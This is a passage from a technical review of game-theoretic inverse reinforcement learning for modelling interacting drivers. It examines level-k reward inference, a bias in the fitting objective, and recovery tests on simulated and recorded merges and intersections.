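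Qₖ(s, a) = Σ πₖ₋₁(b | s) · [R(s′) + γ max Qₖ(s′, a′)], summing over the other driver's actions b

Here πₖ₋₁ is the policy of a level-(k−1) opponent, and the maximum is over the driver's own next actions a′. The formula weights each possible reply by how likely this opponent is to make it. It also assumes the opponent will stay at that level for the rest of the encounter.

Because πₖ₋₁ is already known, the algorithm can treat the opponent as part of the environment and solve a single-person problem. It does this by value iteration, starting from a guess at Q and applying the formula repeatedly until the values stop changing. The softmax rule then turns these values into the driver's level-k policy, πₖ.

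The algorithm does this for both drivers at level 1, then at level 2, and so on up to the highest level the analyst allows. The merging driver's level-2 policy depends on the through-lane driver's level-1 policy, which in turn depends on that driver's reward. Each driver's predicted behaviour therefore comes to depend on both reward functions.

### Estimating each driver's level

The algorithm doesn't know the drivers' levels, so it begins each demonstration by treating all allowed levels as equally likely. After every recorded action, it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule:

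new probability of level k ∝ πₖ(a | s) × old probability of level k

Suppose that only levels 1 and 2 are possible in the merging game, and that the merging driver goes. The probability that she is at level 2 rises from 0.5 to

0.79 × 0.5 / (0.79 × 0.5 + 0.27 × 0.5) = 0.75

If she had yielded, level 1 would have become more likely than level 2, at 77%. A longer recording gives more evidence. If two more actions each favoured level 2 by the same ratio as the first, the probability of level 2 would reach 96%.

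Inferring a player's level only works where the levels act differently. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) gives an example in which a level-2 player always makes the same proposal as a level-0 player, so no amount of that data could tell them apart. Similarly, under the "stationary" rule in the merging game, level-0 and level-2 drivers both go 98% of the time. On an empty road, all levels would probably drive alike.

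The level estimate also depends on the current reward estimates, because the policies πₖ depend on the rewards. A level-1 driver who minds a clash less can go as often as a level-2 driver who minds it more, so the algorithm has to estimate levels and rewards together.

### Changing both rewards at once

Given a pair of levels, the probability of a demonstration is the product of the two drivers' policy probabilities at every time step. The algorithm maximises the logarithm of this probability, averaged over the estimated levels. If w stands for both drivers' reward weights, k for a pair of levels and ξ for a demonstration, the objective is:

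J(w) = Σ P(k | ξ, w) · log P(ξ | w, k), summing over all demonstrations ξ and all pairs of levels k

The fitting then repeats four steps until the weights settle:

1. Compute each driver's policy at every level under the current weights, and how each policy would change with each weight.
2. Estimate both drivers' levels in each demonstration.
3. Add up the gradient of J over the demonstrations. The gradient gives the direction in which J rises fastest.
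4. Move both drivers' weights a small step in that direction.

The first step takes most of the work. At level 0 the gradient is simple, because the policy is a direct rule. Above that, a change in a weight affects Qₖ in two ways. It can change what the opponent is likely to do, and it can change how much the driver values the result. If V(s′) stands for the maximum of Qₖ at the next state, the gradient is:

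∂Qₖ/∂w = Σ [ (∂πₖ₋₁/∂w) · (R(s′) + γV(s′)) + πₖ₋₁ · (∂R(s′)/∂w + γ ∂V(s′)/∂w) ], summing over the opponent's actions b

The first term uses the opponent's gradient from the level below, so the calculation passes gradients up the levels in the same way as policies. The equation has the same recursive form as the one for Qₖ, and value iteration solves both.

The first term can matter more than the second. For example, a level-2 merging driver might go 79% of the time under the original payoffs. If her payoff for a clash were −5 instead of −6, she would go 83% of the time. If the through-lane driver's payoff for a clash were −5 instead of −6, she would go only 56% of the time, because she would expect him to go more often. Her choice is therefore better evidence about his payoff for a clash than about her own, provided she is at level 2 and knows what he wants. A method that fits each driver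 separately would miss this evidence.

There is a technical obstacle in that a maximum has no well-defined gradient when two actions tie. Tian and colleagues replace it with a smooth approximation:

max(x₁, …, xₙ) ≈ (x₁^κ + … + xₙ^κ)^(1/κ)

The approximation becomes exact as κ grows. *Bounded Risk-Sensitive Markov Games* uses κ = 100, which gives 3.02 for two actions that are both worth 3. However, the formula works only for positive values. The earlier paper states this condition and enforces it by keeping all rewards at 1 or above. With values of −6 and 0, the formula gives 6 instead of the true maximum, 0. The features in the 2021 driving model are all squares or sums of squares, so non-negative weights keep the values from going below zero. Someone using negative payoffs, such as those in the merging game, would first have to add a constant to all of them, which doesn't affect the drivers'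 choices.

Gradient steps only find a local optimum, meaning weights that no small change would improve. Different starting weights can therefore lead to different answers.

### What the objective favours

The usual way to fit a model with an unknown level is to maximise the marginal log-likelihood, log P(ξ | w). This is the log of the demonstration's probability after averaging over the prior on levels. Tian and colleagues describe their objective as an approximation to this, but they do not examine the difference. It follows from Bayes' rule, which gives, for any pair of levels k:

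log P(ξ | w, k) = log P(ξ | w) + log [ P(k | ξ, w) / P(k) ]

Averaging both sides over P(k | ξ, w) turns the left side into one demonstration's contribution to J. The result is:

contribution to J = log P(ξ | w) + D

D = Σ P(k | ξ, w) · log [ P(k | ξ, w) / P(k) ], summing over all pairs of levels k

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the estimated level probabilities from the prior, and it measures how much the demonstration has changed them. With a uniform prior, D is zero if the demonstration gives no information about the levels and largest if it identifies them with certainty. J therefore includes a bonus for rewards under which the levels are easy to tell apart, whether or not those rewards are correct.

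This can change the answer. Suppose half of all merging drivers are at level 1 and half at level 2, and each recording contains a single decision by the merging driver. Under the true payoffs, these drivers go in 53% of encounters. If an analyst doubled every payoff for both drivers, level-1 drivers would go 12% of the time and level-2 drivers more than 99%, so each decision would almost identify the driver's level.

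| | Marginal log-likelihood per decision | Objective J per decision |
|---|---|---|
| True payoffs | −0.692 | −0.55 |
| Doubled payoffs | −0.693 | −0.19 |

The marginal log-likelihood is slightly higher for the true payoffs, while J is much higher for the doubled ones. Larger payoffs would raise J further, towards its maximum of zero, because every action would then be almost certain under one level or the other. Tian and colleagues regularise the weights, penalising extreme values, and this would limit the problem.

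The bias is also less serious in longer recordings. D can't exceed the logarithm of the number of level pairs, about 1.4 per demonstration when each driver has two possible levels, but the log-likelihood adds up over every time step. If the levels could be identified from a recording under any plausible rewards, D is close to its maximum for all those rewards and no longer favours any of them. The bias is likely to matter most in recordings that are short or in which drivers at different levels behave similarly for most of the time.

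The algorithm includes the gradient of the estimated level probabilities when it updates the weights. A small change would remove the bias: if the algorithm held those probabilities fixed during each step, as standard expectation-maximisation does, the step would follow the gradient of the marginal log-likelihood exactly. *Bounded Risk-Sensitive Markov Games* instead avoids the bias by averaging the action's probability at each time step over the levels estimated from earlier steps, before taking the logarithm. By the chain rule of probability, these terms add up to the marginal log-likelihood.

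Since D is never negative, J is at least as high as the marginal log-likelihood. Comparing J with the log-likelihood of a one-level method would therefore slightly favor the multi-level method.

### What the algorithm assumes about drivers

The method assumes that each driver's level stays constant within a demonstration, which Tian and colleagues themselves doubt. In their traffic data, drivers seemed to compete briefly for the higher level at the start of some encounters. In *Act to Reason* (2021), a model of highway merging, drivers instead select a level in real time according to the traffic around them.

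Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, also identify the constant reasoning level as a limitation. Their method learns one shared reward and lets the number of time steps a person plans ahead change with the state, but it does not model reasoning about another player. In a simulated highway task with 47 participants, it predicted 72% of actions in unseen episodes, against 63% for a standard method with a single policy. In a pedestrian-crossing task with 52 participants, the figures were 65% and 55%. Some of this gain may come simply from having several policies to mix, but the results are still a reason to expect that a driver's reasoning level could change during a merge too.

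The second assumption is that each driver thinks the other has the same λ as she does, so a careful driver expects the other to be careful too. Laboratory evidence is against this. Wright and Leyton-Brown fitted a model in which level-2 players could be wrong about how precisely level-1 players choose. In their fit, level-2 players had a λ of about 0.56 and level-1 players had a λ of 0.16, but level-2 players acted as if level-1 players had a λ of 0.05. If a level-2 driver in the merging game had λ = 1 and assumed the other driver's λ was smaller than hers by the same ratio (0.05 to 0.56), she would go 32% of the time instead of 79%. Her behaviour would then be hard to distinguish from a level-1 driver's.

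Wright and Leyton-Brown suggest another reading, that the figure is low because level-2 players expect a mixture of level-0 and level-1 opponents. Either way, requiring a single, commonly known λ made the unseen choices several thousand times less probable in total, whereas leaving out level 2 made them about 10²¹ times less probable. *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (2024) describes an extension, "belief noise", that lets players expect a different amount of noise from their opponents.

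The algorithm also assumes that drivers know each other's rewards. When it computes what a level-2 merging driver expects, it uses its current estimate of the through-lane driver's weights, as though the merging driver knew them. *Level-2 Inverse Games for Inferring Agents' Estimates of Others' Objectives* (Khan, Li and Fridovich-Keil, 2025) studies what happens when this assumption is false. In its example, two drivers each want the other's lane, but each misjudges where the other wants to go, and they deadlock. An observer who assumes that they know each other's aims concludes that both want to stay where they are.

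Khan and colleagues instead estimate each player's objective together with that player's beliefs about the others' objectives. "Level 2" in their title refers to these beliefs, not to a reasoning depth of k = 2. Each player computes an equilibrium of the game she believes she is playing, so the method allows players to be wrong about each other's objectives but doesn't limit how deeply they reason. The method recovered mismatched beliefs in a simulated lane change. But it has more unknowns to estimate, and data can improve the estimate of a belief only if that belief affects what the player does.

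The last assumption is that the problem is small enough for value iteration, which needs a finite list of states. Tian and colleagues divide the two cars' positions and speeds into a grid of 250,000 states. Each update must solve for both drivers' values at every level over the whole grid, then do the same for the gradients. Adding a third car with 50 positions and 5 speeds would increase the grid to 62.5 million states. Tian and colleagues suggest replacing the tables with deep Q-learning, which estimates the values with a neural network. *Driver Modeling through Deep Reinforcement Learning and Behavioral Game Theory* (2020) had already combined level-k reasoning with deep reinforcement learning to produce driver policies. Learning rewards would also require gradients through those networks at every level.

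### Weights still belong to a position

The algorithm doesn't assume that a particular driver leads, because it estimates the reasoning levels separately for each recording. But it still assigns reward weights by the car's position, with one set for the merging car in every demonstration and another for the through-lane car, whoever is driving. If a timid driver merges in one recording and a bold driver merges in another, both get the same weights, so the algorithm can represent the difference between them only as a difference in reasoning level or as noise.

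## Tests on simulated players whose rewards are known

Researchers who fit reward weights to recorded traffic can't check them against the true values, because real drivers' weights are unknown. In a simulation, researchers choose the weights, compute how players with those weights would act, and check whether the method recovers the weights from the actions. Lin and colleagues' soccer experiment worked this way.

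A recovery test can reveal a faulty algorithm, a shortage of data, or rewards that the players' behaviour doesn't fully determine, but it can't show that people act like the simulated players. Most of these tests use the same behavioural model to generate the actions and to fit the rewards, so a good result means that the method would work if people followed that model.

Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, provide a clean example. They simulated zero-sum games with ten actions per player, in which the payoff was a weighted sum of five features and both players followed a quantal response equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, any two actions a and a′ of player 1 satisfy:

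log [π₁(a) / π₁(a′)] = λ · [U₁(a, π₂) − U₁(a′, π₂)]

The observed action frequencies give the left side of the equation, and the right side is linear in the reward weights, so ordinary least squares can estimate the weights multiplied by λ. The error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of observations, so quadrupling the data roughly halved it. If an error stops falling as the data grow, something other than chance is causing it.

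### Pac-Man and a simulated merge

Tian and colleagues tested their algorithm on two games. For each, they simulated 30 interactions with random starting positions and random reasoning levels. The players followed the same level-k model that the algorithm fits. The researchers had tuned the players' true weights by hand until the behaviour looked reasonable.

In the first game, Pac-Man collects dots in a maze while a ghost tries to stop him. At each step, each player moves one square or stays put. In the table, d is the distance between the two players, l is Pac-Man's distance to the nearest dot, and n is the number of dots left.

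| Feature | Pac-Man | Ghost |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | exp(d) | 1/d |
| Proximity | 1/l | 1/l |
| Winning | 1/n | n |

With these features, the game is competitive but general-sum, except in a trivial case. Tian and colleagues call it zero-sum, but that would require the two players' rewards to add up to zero in every state. The safety terms can't cancel at every distance unless both have zero weight, because one grows exponentially with d and the other shrinks. The winning terms can't cancel for every n either. Only the proximity terms could, if the players gave them opposite weights. The algorithm also learns separate weights for the ghost, which would be unnecessary in a zero-sum game.

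The second game is a merge on a two-lane road, with a decision every half second. The car in the lower lane has to move into the upper lane, where another car is travelling. The three driving features are progress, safety and comfort. Progress increases with speed and with movement towards the target lane. Safety increases with distance from other cars and obstacles, up to a limit. Comfort is defined as the square of the acceleration, so a driver who likes a smooth ride would need a negative weight on it.

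The fit would recover that weight equally well whatever the feature was called, because it uses the same formula as the simulated players. So this kind of test can't show whether the chosen features describe what people care about.

In both games, the log-likelihood of the demonstrations rose during fitting and approached its value under the true model. This suggests that the gradient steps did not get stuck at a poor local optimum. It is weaker evidence that the learned rewards are correct, since other weights might explain 30 interactions just as well.

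Tian and colleagues therefore also compared the learned weights with the true ones, using two correlation coefficients. Pearson's coefficient measures how close the relationship is to a straight line, and Spearman's compares only rank order. They plot both coefficients and describe them as high, but give no numbers in the text.

A high correlation is weaker evidence with three weights than with thirty. Three weights have only six possible orders, so a random order has a Spearman correlation of at least 0.5 with the true order half the time. Three random numbers drawn from a bell curve have a Pearson correlation above 0.9 with the true weights about 14% of the time. High correlations would arise by chance less often if the calculation pooled both players' weights.

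Adding a constant to every weight also leaves Pearson's coefficient unchanged. If the true weights were 1, 2 and 3 and the learned weights were 11, 12 and 13, the correlation would be perfect. But the third feature would matter three times as much as the first under the true weights, and only about 1.2 times as much under the learned ones.

The same plots include two other methods, one that assumes every player reasons to a depth of one and one that fits a leader-follower model. Tian and colleagues describe this comparison as mainly a sanity check, because their method should do better when the simulated players follow its model. The experiment supports the claim that the algorithm works on level-k players, but it does not show whether the algorithm works better than the alternatives on people.

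### Matching behaviour without matching weights

The algorithm in these tests assumes that the players know each other's rewards. Wu, Sequeira and Pynadath (2023), in *Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning*, drop this assumption in a method called MIRL-ToM. The analyst supplies a few "profiles", which are candidate reward functions that a player might attribute to a teammate. The method then has two stages:

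1. After each of the teammate's actions, it updates the probability of each profile by Bayes' rule. This gives an estimate of what the player believed about the teammate at each moment.
2. It fits the player's own reward with maximum-entropy IRL, simulating a teammate who acts according to those changing beliefs.

Wu and colleagues tested this on a search-and-rescue task in which two players, a Medic and an Explorer, search a grid for victims. The Medic prepares each victim for evacuation and can call the Explorer for help. To evacuate a victim, both players have to be in the same square and choose to evacuate at the same time. The researchers generated 16 trajectories of 25 steps each, with players who knew each other's rewards exactly. They then ran the fit with four sets of profiles.

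The table gives the Explorer's results for the three sets with which the fit converged. The behaviour gap is the total difference between the feature totals in the demonstrations and those the learned weights produce. Even the true weights have a gap of 2.25, because the players choose with some randomness.

| Profiles supplied for the Medic | Going to help | Searching | Evacuating | Behaviour gap |
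|---|---|---|---|---|
| (True weights of the Explorer) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 2.25 |
| True reward only | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.76 | 3.06 |
| True, opposite and random | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 2.13 |
| Random, task-only and social-only | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.30 | 1.26 |

With the true, opposite and random profiles, evacuating went from the most important feature to the least important. The learned weights had a Pearson correlation of −0.57 with the true weights, yet they reproduced the feature totals as well as the true weights did. This is probably because an Explorer who always answers the Medic's calls is present for the evacuations, whether he cares about helping or about evacuating.

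The Medic's weights were also inaccurate. The fits gave evacuating a weight of 0.25 to 0.28, when its true weight was 0.63, and waiting a weight of 0.23 to 0.27, when its true weight was 0.03. These errors remained even when the method was given the teammate's true reward. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the weights don't match exactly, but argue that similarity of behaviour is a better measure of success. That measure is reasonable for predicting this team in this task, but less reassuring if the aim is to learn what the players want or to predict how they would act with a different teammate.

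With the fourth set, the method assumed the teammate's goals were the exact opposite of the true ones, and the weights never converged. A teammate with opposite goals would not help with evacuations, so no weights for the learner could reproduce the evacuations in the data. When the opposite goals were only one of three candidates, the Bayesian update made them very improbable and the fit converged.

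An analyst can tell that something is wrong when the fit fails to converge, but may not notice smaller errors in the profiles. The set of random, task-only and social-only profiles did not include the true reward, yet its fit converged and came closest to the Explorer's behaviour. Wu and colleagues did not test whether that advantage was statistically significant.

Another test used simulated players who start out unsure of each other's goals and learn about them during the task, which is closer to how strangers work together. The method again reproduced the players' behaviour well, with behaviour gaps of 2.55 for the Medic and 2.63 for the Explorer.

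### Three estimators for two-by-two games

Aguirre Salazar, Moatemri and Tatarenko (2026), in *Inverse Learning in 2 × 2 Games*, compared three ways of inferring rewards when each of two players has two actions. They used a Chicken game, which has the same structure as the merging game in this report, and an intersection in SUMO, a program that simulates individual vehicles in traffic. The three estimators make different assumptions about behaviour:

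- **ICE** looks for weights that make the observed frequencies an approximate correlated equilibrium, in which players can coordinate through a shared signal.
- **CE-ML** also assumes a correlated equilibrium, but maximises the likelihood of the observations. In these games, every correlated equilibrium is a mixture of at most five basic ones, and CE-ML estimates the mixing proportions along with the weights.
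- **LBR-ML** assumes that both players repeatedly make a softmax response to the other's last action, and estimates each player's λ as well as the weights.

In LBR-ML, players respond simultaneously, which makes coordination difficult. In the merging game, if both drivers yielded last time, both are now likely to go, and after that both are likely to yield. With λ = 1, each driver in the long run goes about half the time, independently of the other, and both go in 25% of encounters. Clashes are far rarer when the drivers take turns revising their choices, as in Yu, Song and Ermon's model.

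In two of the experiments, the researchers drew the players' actions from a correlated equilibrium of a game with known weights. This matches the model used in ICE and CE-ML but not the one used in LBR-ML. The table gives the average absolute error in the weights for different numbers of observations.

| Estimator | Chicken, 500 | Chicken, 1,000 | Chicken, 2,000 | Traffic, 500 | Traffic, 1,000 | Traffic, 2,000 |
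|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICE | 0.133 | 0.133 | 0.126 | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| CE-ML | 0.133 | 0.114 | 0.084 | 0.019 | 0.017 | 0.017 |
| LBR-ML | 0.155 | 0.433 | 0.131 | 0.041 | 0.040 | 0.043 |

For comparison, ignoring the data and giving every feature the same weight, with each player's weights adding up to 1, would give an average error of 0.15 in the Chicken game and about 0.20 in the traffic game. In the Chicken game, only CE-ML did much better than this, and only with the larger samples.

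Part of the difficulty is that the Chicken data contain little information. The frequencies of the four outcomes add up to 1, so they provide only three independent numbers. CE-ML uses these to estimate four independent mixing proportions as well as the players' weights. Many combinations would fit equally well, even with a larger sample. In the traffic game, the payoffs depend on the cars' speeds and distances, which vary between encounters, and this variation probably helps. The true weights were also unusually simple, with a single feature accounting for at least 90% of each driver's total.

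LBR-ML had a lower error than ICE in the traffic game, even though ICE used the right solution concept and LBR-ML's behavioural model was wrong. ICE's error hardly changed with more data, which suggests that its main problem was how it chose among the many weights that satisfy the equilibrium conditions.

LBR-ML's error almost tripled in the Chicken game when the sample grew from 500 to 1,000. Aguirre Salazar and colleagues link this to the fitted λ, which rose from 0.5 to 2 for both players and made the model more sensitive to sampling noise. The scale of the weights may also have contributed. Behaviour depends only on λ multiplied by the weights, so dividing every weight by four would offset a fourfold rise in λ. Dividing correct weights by four would by itself create an average error of 0.375. Much of the increase in error could therefore come from an arbitrary choice of scale, unless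 the researchers rescaled the fitted weights before comparing them with the true ones.

The other two experiments measured how well the estimators predicted actions. When a signal told each driver what to do, CE-ML predicted 86.4% of decisions correctly and ICE predicted 41.8%. When the SUMO drivers acted independently, with no equilibrium built into the simulation, neither method matched the data well. LBR-ML predicted 72.6% of decisions correctly, whether the researchers fixed both λs at 1 or estimated them. Estimating them gave values of 1 and 3 and brought the predicted frequencies of the four outcomes closer to the observed ones. The higher value may simply reflect stronger preferences.

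### When the fitted model is wrong

Some errors in the model distort the rewards more than others, and a wrong λ does relatively little harm. Virk and colleagues simulated players with λ = 0.5 and fitted them with the method of Liao and colleagues, which requires the analyst to supply λ. The true weight vector had a length of 1. The error was 0.14 with the correct λ, 0.50 when the analyst assumed λ = 1, and 1.04 when the analyst assumed λ = 0.25. The last two errors are almost exactly what halving and doubling every weight would produce, which would leave the ratios between weights unchanged.

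Virk and colleagues' own method estimates λ from the data and had an error of 0.12. Estimating λ this way requires the length of the true weight vector, so the method replaces one piece of prior knowledge with another. When they gave it lengths between a tenth and ten times the true value, it still recovered the relative weights accurately.

They also left one of the five features out of the fit. With more data, the weights approached the best approximation possible with the other four, and the predicted behaviour stayed fairly close to the truth. However, they had generated the features independently at random, so the remaining features tended to absorb little of the missing one's effect. Features of real driving are often related, which may be why the courtesy feature changed other weights so much in Sun and colleagues' lane-change study.

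A wrong assumption about how players anticipate each other can also change the relative weights. In their earlier paper on risk-sensitive players, Tian and colleagues simulated two people leaving a room by different doors without colliding. The players were at level 1 or level 2 and distorted probabilities as predicted by cumulative prospect theory, a model of how people judge risks. The method had to recover 25 navigation rewards for each player, so the correlations are much more informative than those for three weights.

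From 100 demonstrations, the matching method identified one player's level correctly 86% of the time and the other's 92% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Tian and colleagues also fitted a leader-follower model to the same players, treating each one as a follower who knew the other's path. The table gives the correlations between the learned and true rewards.

| | Matching model | Leader-follower model |
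|---|---|---|
| Pearson, player 1 | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| Pearson, player 2 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Spearman, player 1 | 0.82 | 0.53 |
| Spearman, player 2 | 0.76 | 0.47 |

The leader-follower fit recovered part of the pattern, but much less than the fit without assigned roles. The comparison can't show how much of the loss came from the assumed roles, because the leader-follower model also left out the players' attitudes to risk. A fairer test would have treated risk the same way in both models.

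A wrong model can still fit the data well, as the merging game shows. Suppose that half the drivers in each position are at level 1 and half at level 2, that they meet at random, and that λ = 1. With the usual payoffs and a level-0 driver who chooses at random, each driver goes in about 53% of encounters. The two drivers' choices are independent, so both go in about 28% of encounters.

Suppose an analyst knows every payoff except the one for a clash, and assumes a quantal response equilibrium in which both drivers behave alike. A clash payoff of about −3.4 reproduces these frequencies exactly, although the true payoff is −6. The analyst would conclude that drivers mind a clash little more than half as much as they do, and could not discover the mistake from any number of single-decision recordings. Recording several decisions by the same driver could expose it, because a level-2 driver would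 keep going more often than a level-1 driver, whereas the equilibrium model predicts no lasting difference between drivers.

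## Tests on recorded driving

Researchers can judge a method on recorded traffic only by how well it predicts driving they did not use to fit it. Tian and colleagues ran this test on merges from INTERACTION, an international collection of recorded vehicle movements. They chose a location where one lane ends and its drivers have to move into the next. They fitted the reward weights to 30 merges, sampled every half second, and tested them on 15 others.

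### The merging test

Tian and colleagues compared their method with the two baselines from their simulations, the one-step model and the leader-follower fit. Both baselines used the same three features. For each test merge, they simulated both cars with the learned rewards and compared the result with the recording.

| Method | Average distance from recorded paths | Accuracy on who yields |
|---|---|---|
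| Inferred reasoning levels | 10.86 | 0.93 |
| Everyone at one step | 17.38 | 0.73 |
| Leader-follower | 24.02 | 0.60 |

The method with inferred levels did best on both measures. Tian and colleagues describe its advantage as significant, but they report no statistical test and give no unit or spread for the distances. The two measures also overlap, since a simulation that gets the order of the cars wrong will usually put both cars in the wrong place.

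If there is one yielding decision per test merge, the accuracies correspond to 14, 11 and 9 correct out of 15. All three methods were tested on the same merges, so only the merges on which they disagreed help to compare them. In the most favourable case for the new method, it was right on three merges that the one-step baseline got wrong, and never the reverse. Two equally good methods that disagreed on three merges would split this unevenly a quarter of the time. The same calculation for the leader-follower baseline gives about 6%. These results are encouraging, but 15 merges are too few to firmly distinguish the new method from the one-step baseline.

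One test merge, which Tian and colleagues chose for its complexity, shows how the baselines fail. In the recording, both drivers speed up at first. The merging driver then eases off slightly, sees the other driver slow down, and accelerates into the gap. The method with inferred levels reproduced this sequence. Under the one-step baseline, both cars tried to yield and were deadlocked until the end of the lane forced the merging car to go. Two level-1 drivers in the merging game often get stuck in the same way.

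Under the leader-follower baseline, the merging car wrongly gave way. Because each driver adapts to the other's recorded path, this baseline in effect simulates two followers. It did worst even though it had the other car's true path. A fit that includes a real leader might do better. The test also has no equilibrium baseline, so it provides no evidence for Tian and colleagues' objection to equilibrium methods.

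### Extra flexibility, and how the levels were set

The method with inferred levels also gave the training merges a higher likelihood than the baselines did. This advantage appeared in the first few iterations, when the weights were close to their random starting values, so it must have come mostly from the model of how drivers anticipate each other, and only later from better rewards. Tian and colleagues attribute it to flexibility. All three methods fit three weights for each position, but theirs also estimates two reasoning levels for every merge, and they report no penalty for this added complexity.

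Testing on new merges normally guards against excess flexibility. Here that protection depends on how Tian and colleagues set the levels in the test merges, which they do not explain. If they estimated the levels from the complete test recordings, the method had information about the outcomes it was supposed to predict.

The merging game shows how much this could matter. In the earlier example with an even mix of level-1 and level-2 merging drivers, the merging driver goes in 53% of encounters. An analyst who does not know a driver's level can do no better than predict that she will go, which is right 53% of the time. But suppose he first looks at what she did, picks the level that makes it more likely, and then gives the usual action for that level as his prediction. If she went, he picks level 2 and predicts that she goes. If she yielded, he picks level 1 and predicts that she yields. He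 is right every time, but only because he used her action to choose the level.

This is an extreme case, because the analyst uses the same single action twice. The advantage would be smaller in a longer recording, and it would disappear if the researchers estimated the levels only from the part of the merge before the simulation began, or averaged over all possible levels.

### What the learned weights looked like

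Tian and colleagues repeated each fit 15 times from random starting weights. Using their method, they found that merging drivers balance progress, comfort and safety, while through-lane drivers care more about progress and comfort. The researchers find this plausible because drivers with the right of way tend to leave responsibility for safety to others. The one-step baseline gave drivers in both positions weights that favoured safety and comfort.

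The leader-follower fit also favoured safety and comfort for the merging drivers. For the through-lane drivers, the random starting point determined which of two clusters its weights ended up in, one emphasising safety and the other progress. The clusters don't represent two kinds of driver, because each fit learns one set of weights for everyone in that position.

Tian and colleagues attribute the two clusters to the assigned roles. A wrong role can bias the weights, but a biased fit could still have a single answer. The two clusters suggest that, once the roles are fixed, very different weights explain the recordings about equally well. The paper's own method gives a more consistent answer, which is reassuring about the optimisation, although a fit can consistently arrive at the wrong weights.

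There are two more reasons to be cautious about the weights. Through-lane drivers may care about safety as much as anyone but be confident that the merging car will wait. If the level-k model underestimates that confidence, their fitted safety weight will be too low. Also, the comfort feature as published rewards hard acceleration and braking if its weight is positive.

### How often one driver moves first

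The case against fixed roles would be stronger if real merges often had no clear leader. Li, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Game Wisely*, measured this in six traffic datasets, including INTERACTION. For each car, they computed the speed it would have had if it had simply followed its lane, allowing for curves and stop lines. They then found when its actual speed first differed from this by more than 0.3 m/s for at least 0.4 seconds. If the two cars' changes began within 0.4 seconds of each other, the researchers counted them as concurrent.

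In 225 merges from INTERACTION, the two cars changed concurrently in 59%, one changed before the other in 37%, and only one changed in 4%. When one car changed first, the order was stable in 87% of cases, so about a third of all the merges had a stable first mover. In the other five datasets, the changes were concurrent in 44% to 58% of merges.

Li and colleagues conclude that simultaneous and leader-follower games each describe a substantial share of traffic. This supports the objection to assigning the same roles in every recording when learning rewards. A fixed-leader fit requires each merge to have a stable first mover, and that driver must be in the same position every time.

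However, timing is an imperfect guide to roles. A through-lane driver who holds her speed and counts on the other driver to adapt is behaving like a leader, but she has no speed change to measure. Li and colleagues also point out that the order of speed changes does not establish how drivers make decisions or what they know.

### A Nash game against its own variants

*Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Heterogeneous Driver Interactions at Urban Intersections* (Khakpour, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the most informative recent comparison. In a differential game, the players choose continuous movements, here steering and acceleration, instead of picking from a short list of actions. Each driver minimises a cost that covers speed, lane position, effort, the gap to the car ahead and predicted conflicts with crossing traffic. The model solves for a Nash equilibrium of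 these costs, so it needs no leader. Khakpour and colleagues use the equilibrium to compute how conflicts resolve, and do not claim that drivers solve games.

The recordings come from four intersections in Washington, D.C., during the evening rush hour. The training set has 370 encounters with 819 vehicles, and the test set has 42 encounters with 96 vehicles. For each training vehicle, the researchers estimated ten parameters by repeatedly solving the game and comparing the simulated positions with the recorded ones. They could not do this for test vehicles without using the recorded positions they were trying to predict, so they gave each test vehicle the average parameters of training vehicles making the same kind of movement at the same kind of intersection.

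They compared the game with four other models:

- **Independent prediction** uses the same costs, but each driver plans around a fixed forecast of the other cars and assumes that they will not react.
- **Shared team cost** uses the same costs, but all drivers minimise the total together.
- **An IRL driver model** learns one reward for all drivers and assumes that other cars keep their initial velocity.
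- **SUMO**, the traffic simulator, uses rules for following and giving way.

The table gives the average position error in metres. This error compares each car's predicted and recorded positions at the same instants, so a prediction that follows the right path too late also counts as wrong. In the cross-validation, the researchers divided the training encounters into ten parts and predicted each part with parameters estimated from the other nine.

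| Model | Test set, end location known | Test set, only route known | Cross-validation, only route known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash game | 4.33 | 7.42 | 7.45 |
| Independent prediction | 4.41 | 7.79 | 7.78 |
| Shared team cost | 4.09 | 7.91 | 7.77 |
| IRL driver model | 4.16 | 8.03 | 8.38 |
| SUMO | 4.10 | 11.69 | 11.06 |

When the models were given each car's end location, no difference in position error was statistically significant, and the rule-based simulator did as well as the game. The end location already determines most of a car's movement. When the models were given only the route, the Nash game was the most accurate.

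The comparison with the first two alternatives is especially useful because all three models have the same costs and differ only in how drivers take account of each other. If the game's advantage comes from anticipation, it should appear mainly among cars that had a partner, meaning a car ahead or on a conflicting path within 20 metres. The next table shows the advantage in metres in the cross-validation.

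| Nash game compared with | 521 vehicles with a partner | 298 vehicles without a partner |
|---|---|---|
| Independent prediction | 0.47 | 0.07 |
| Shared team cost | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| IRL driver model | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| SUMO | 3.07 | 4.55 |

The first two rows fit that explanation well. They suggest that drivers at these intersections expect others to react and mostly pursue their own goals. The gain is modest, however, at 0.47 metres for vehicles with a partner, or about 6% of the independent model's error. About 90% of the game's squared error lies along the path, so the predicted cars were usually in the correct lane but too far ahead or behind. Part of this error comes from traffic-light timings missing from the dataset.

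In the third row, the game beat the IRL model by as much among cars with no partner as among cars with one, so modelling interaction can't be the main reason for the gap. The two models also use different features, and the IRL model has one reward for everyone while the game has separate averages for six groups. This result is therefore weak evidence that game-theoretic reward learning predicts better than single-driver IRL.

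Another result makes the benefit of modelling interaction less certain. When Khakpour and colleagues removed every cost that depends on other cars and refitted the model to each driver, the training error for vehicles with a partner rose from 0.88 to 1.03 metres. On the test vehicles, which had group-average parameters, removing these costs made no significant difference. The test set is small, though, and an average driver's concern for others may be a poor guide to any particular driver's.

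The solver's starting point also influences which equilibrium it finds, and therefore the order in which the cars pass. The solver starts from plans in which every driver ignores the others. This seems to work reasonably well, since the game reproduced the order of passing in seven of eight test pairs where one car waited for a gap, though the models had the end locations in that check.

### Comparisons in which the game adds little

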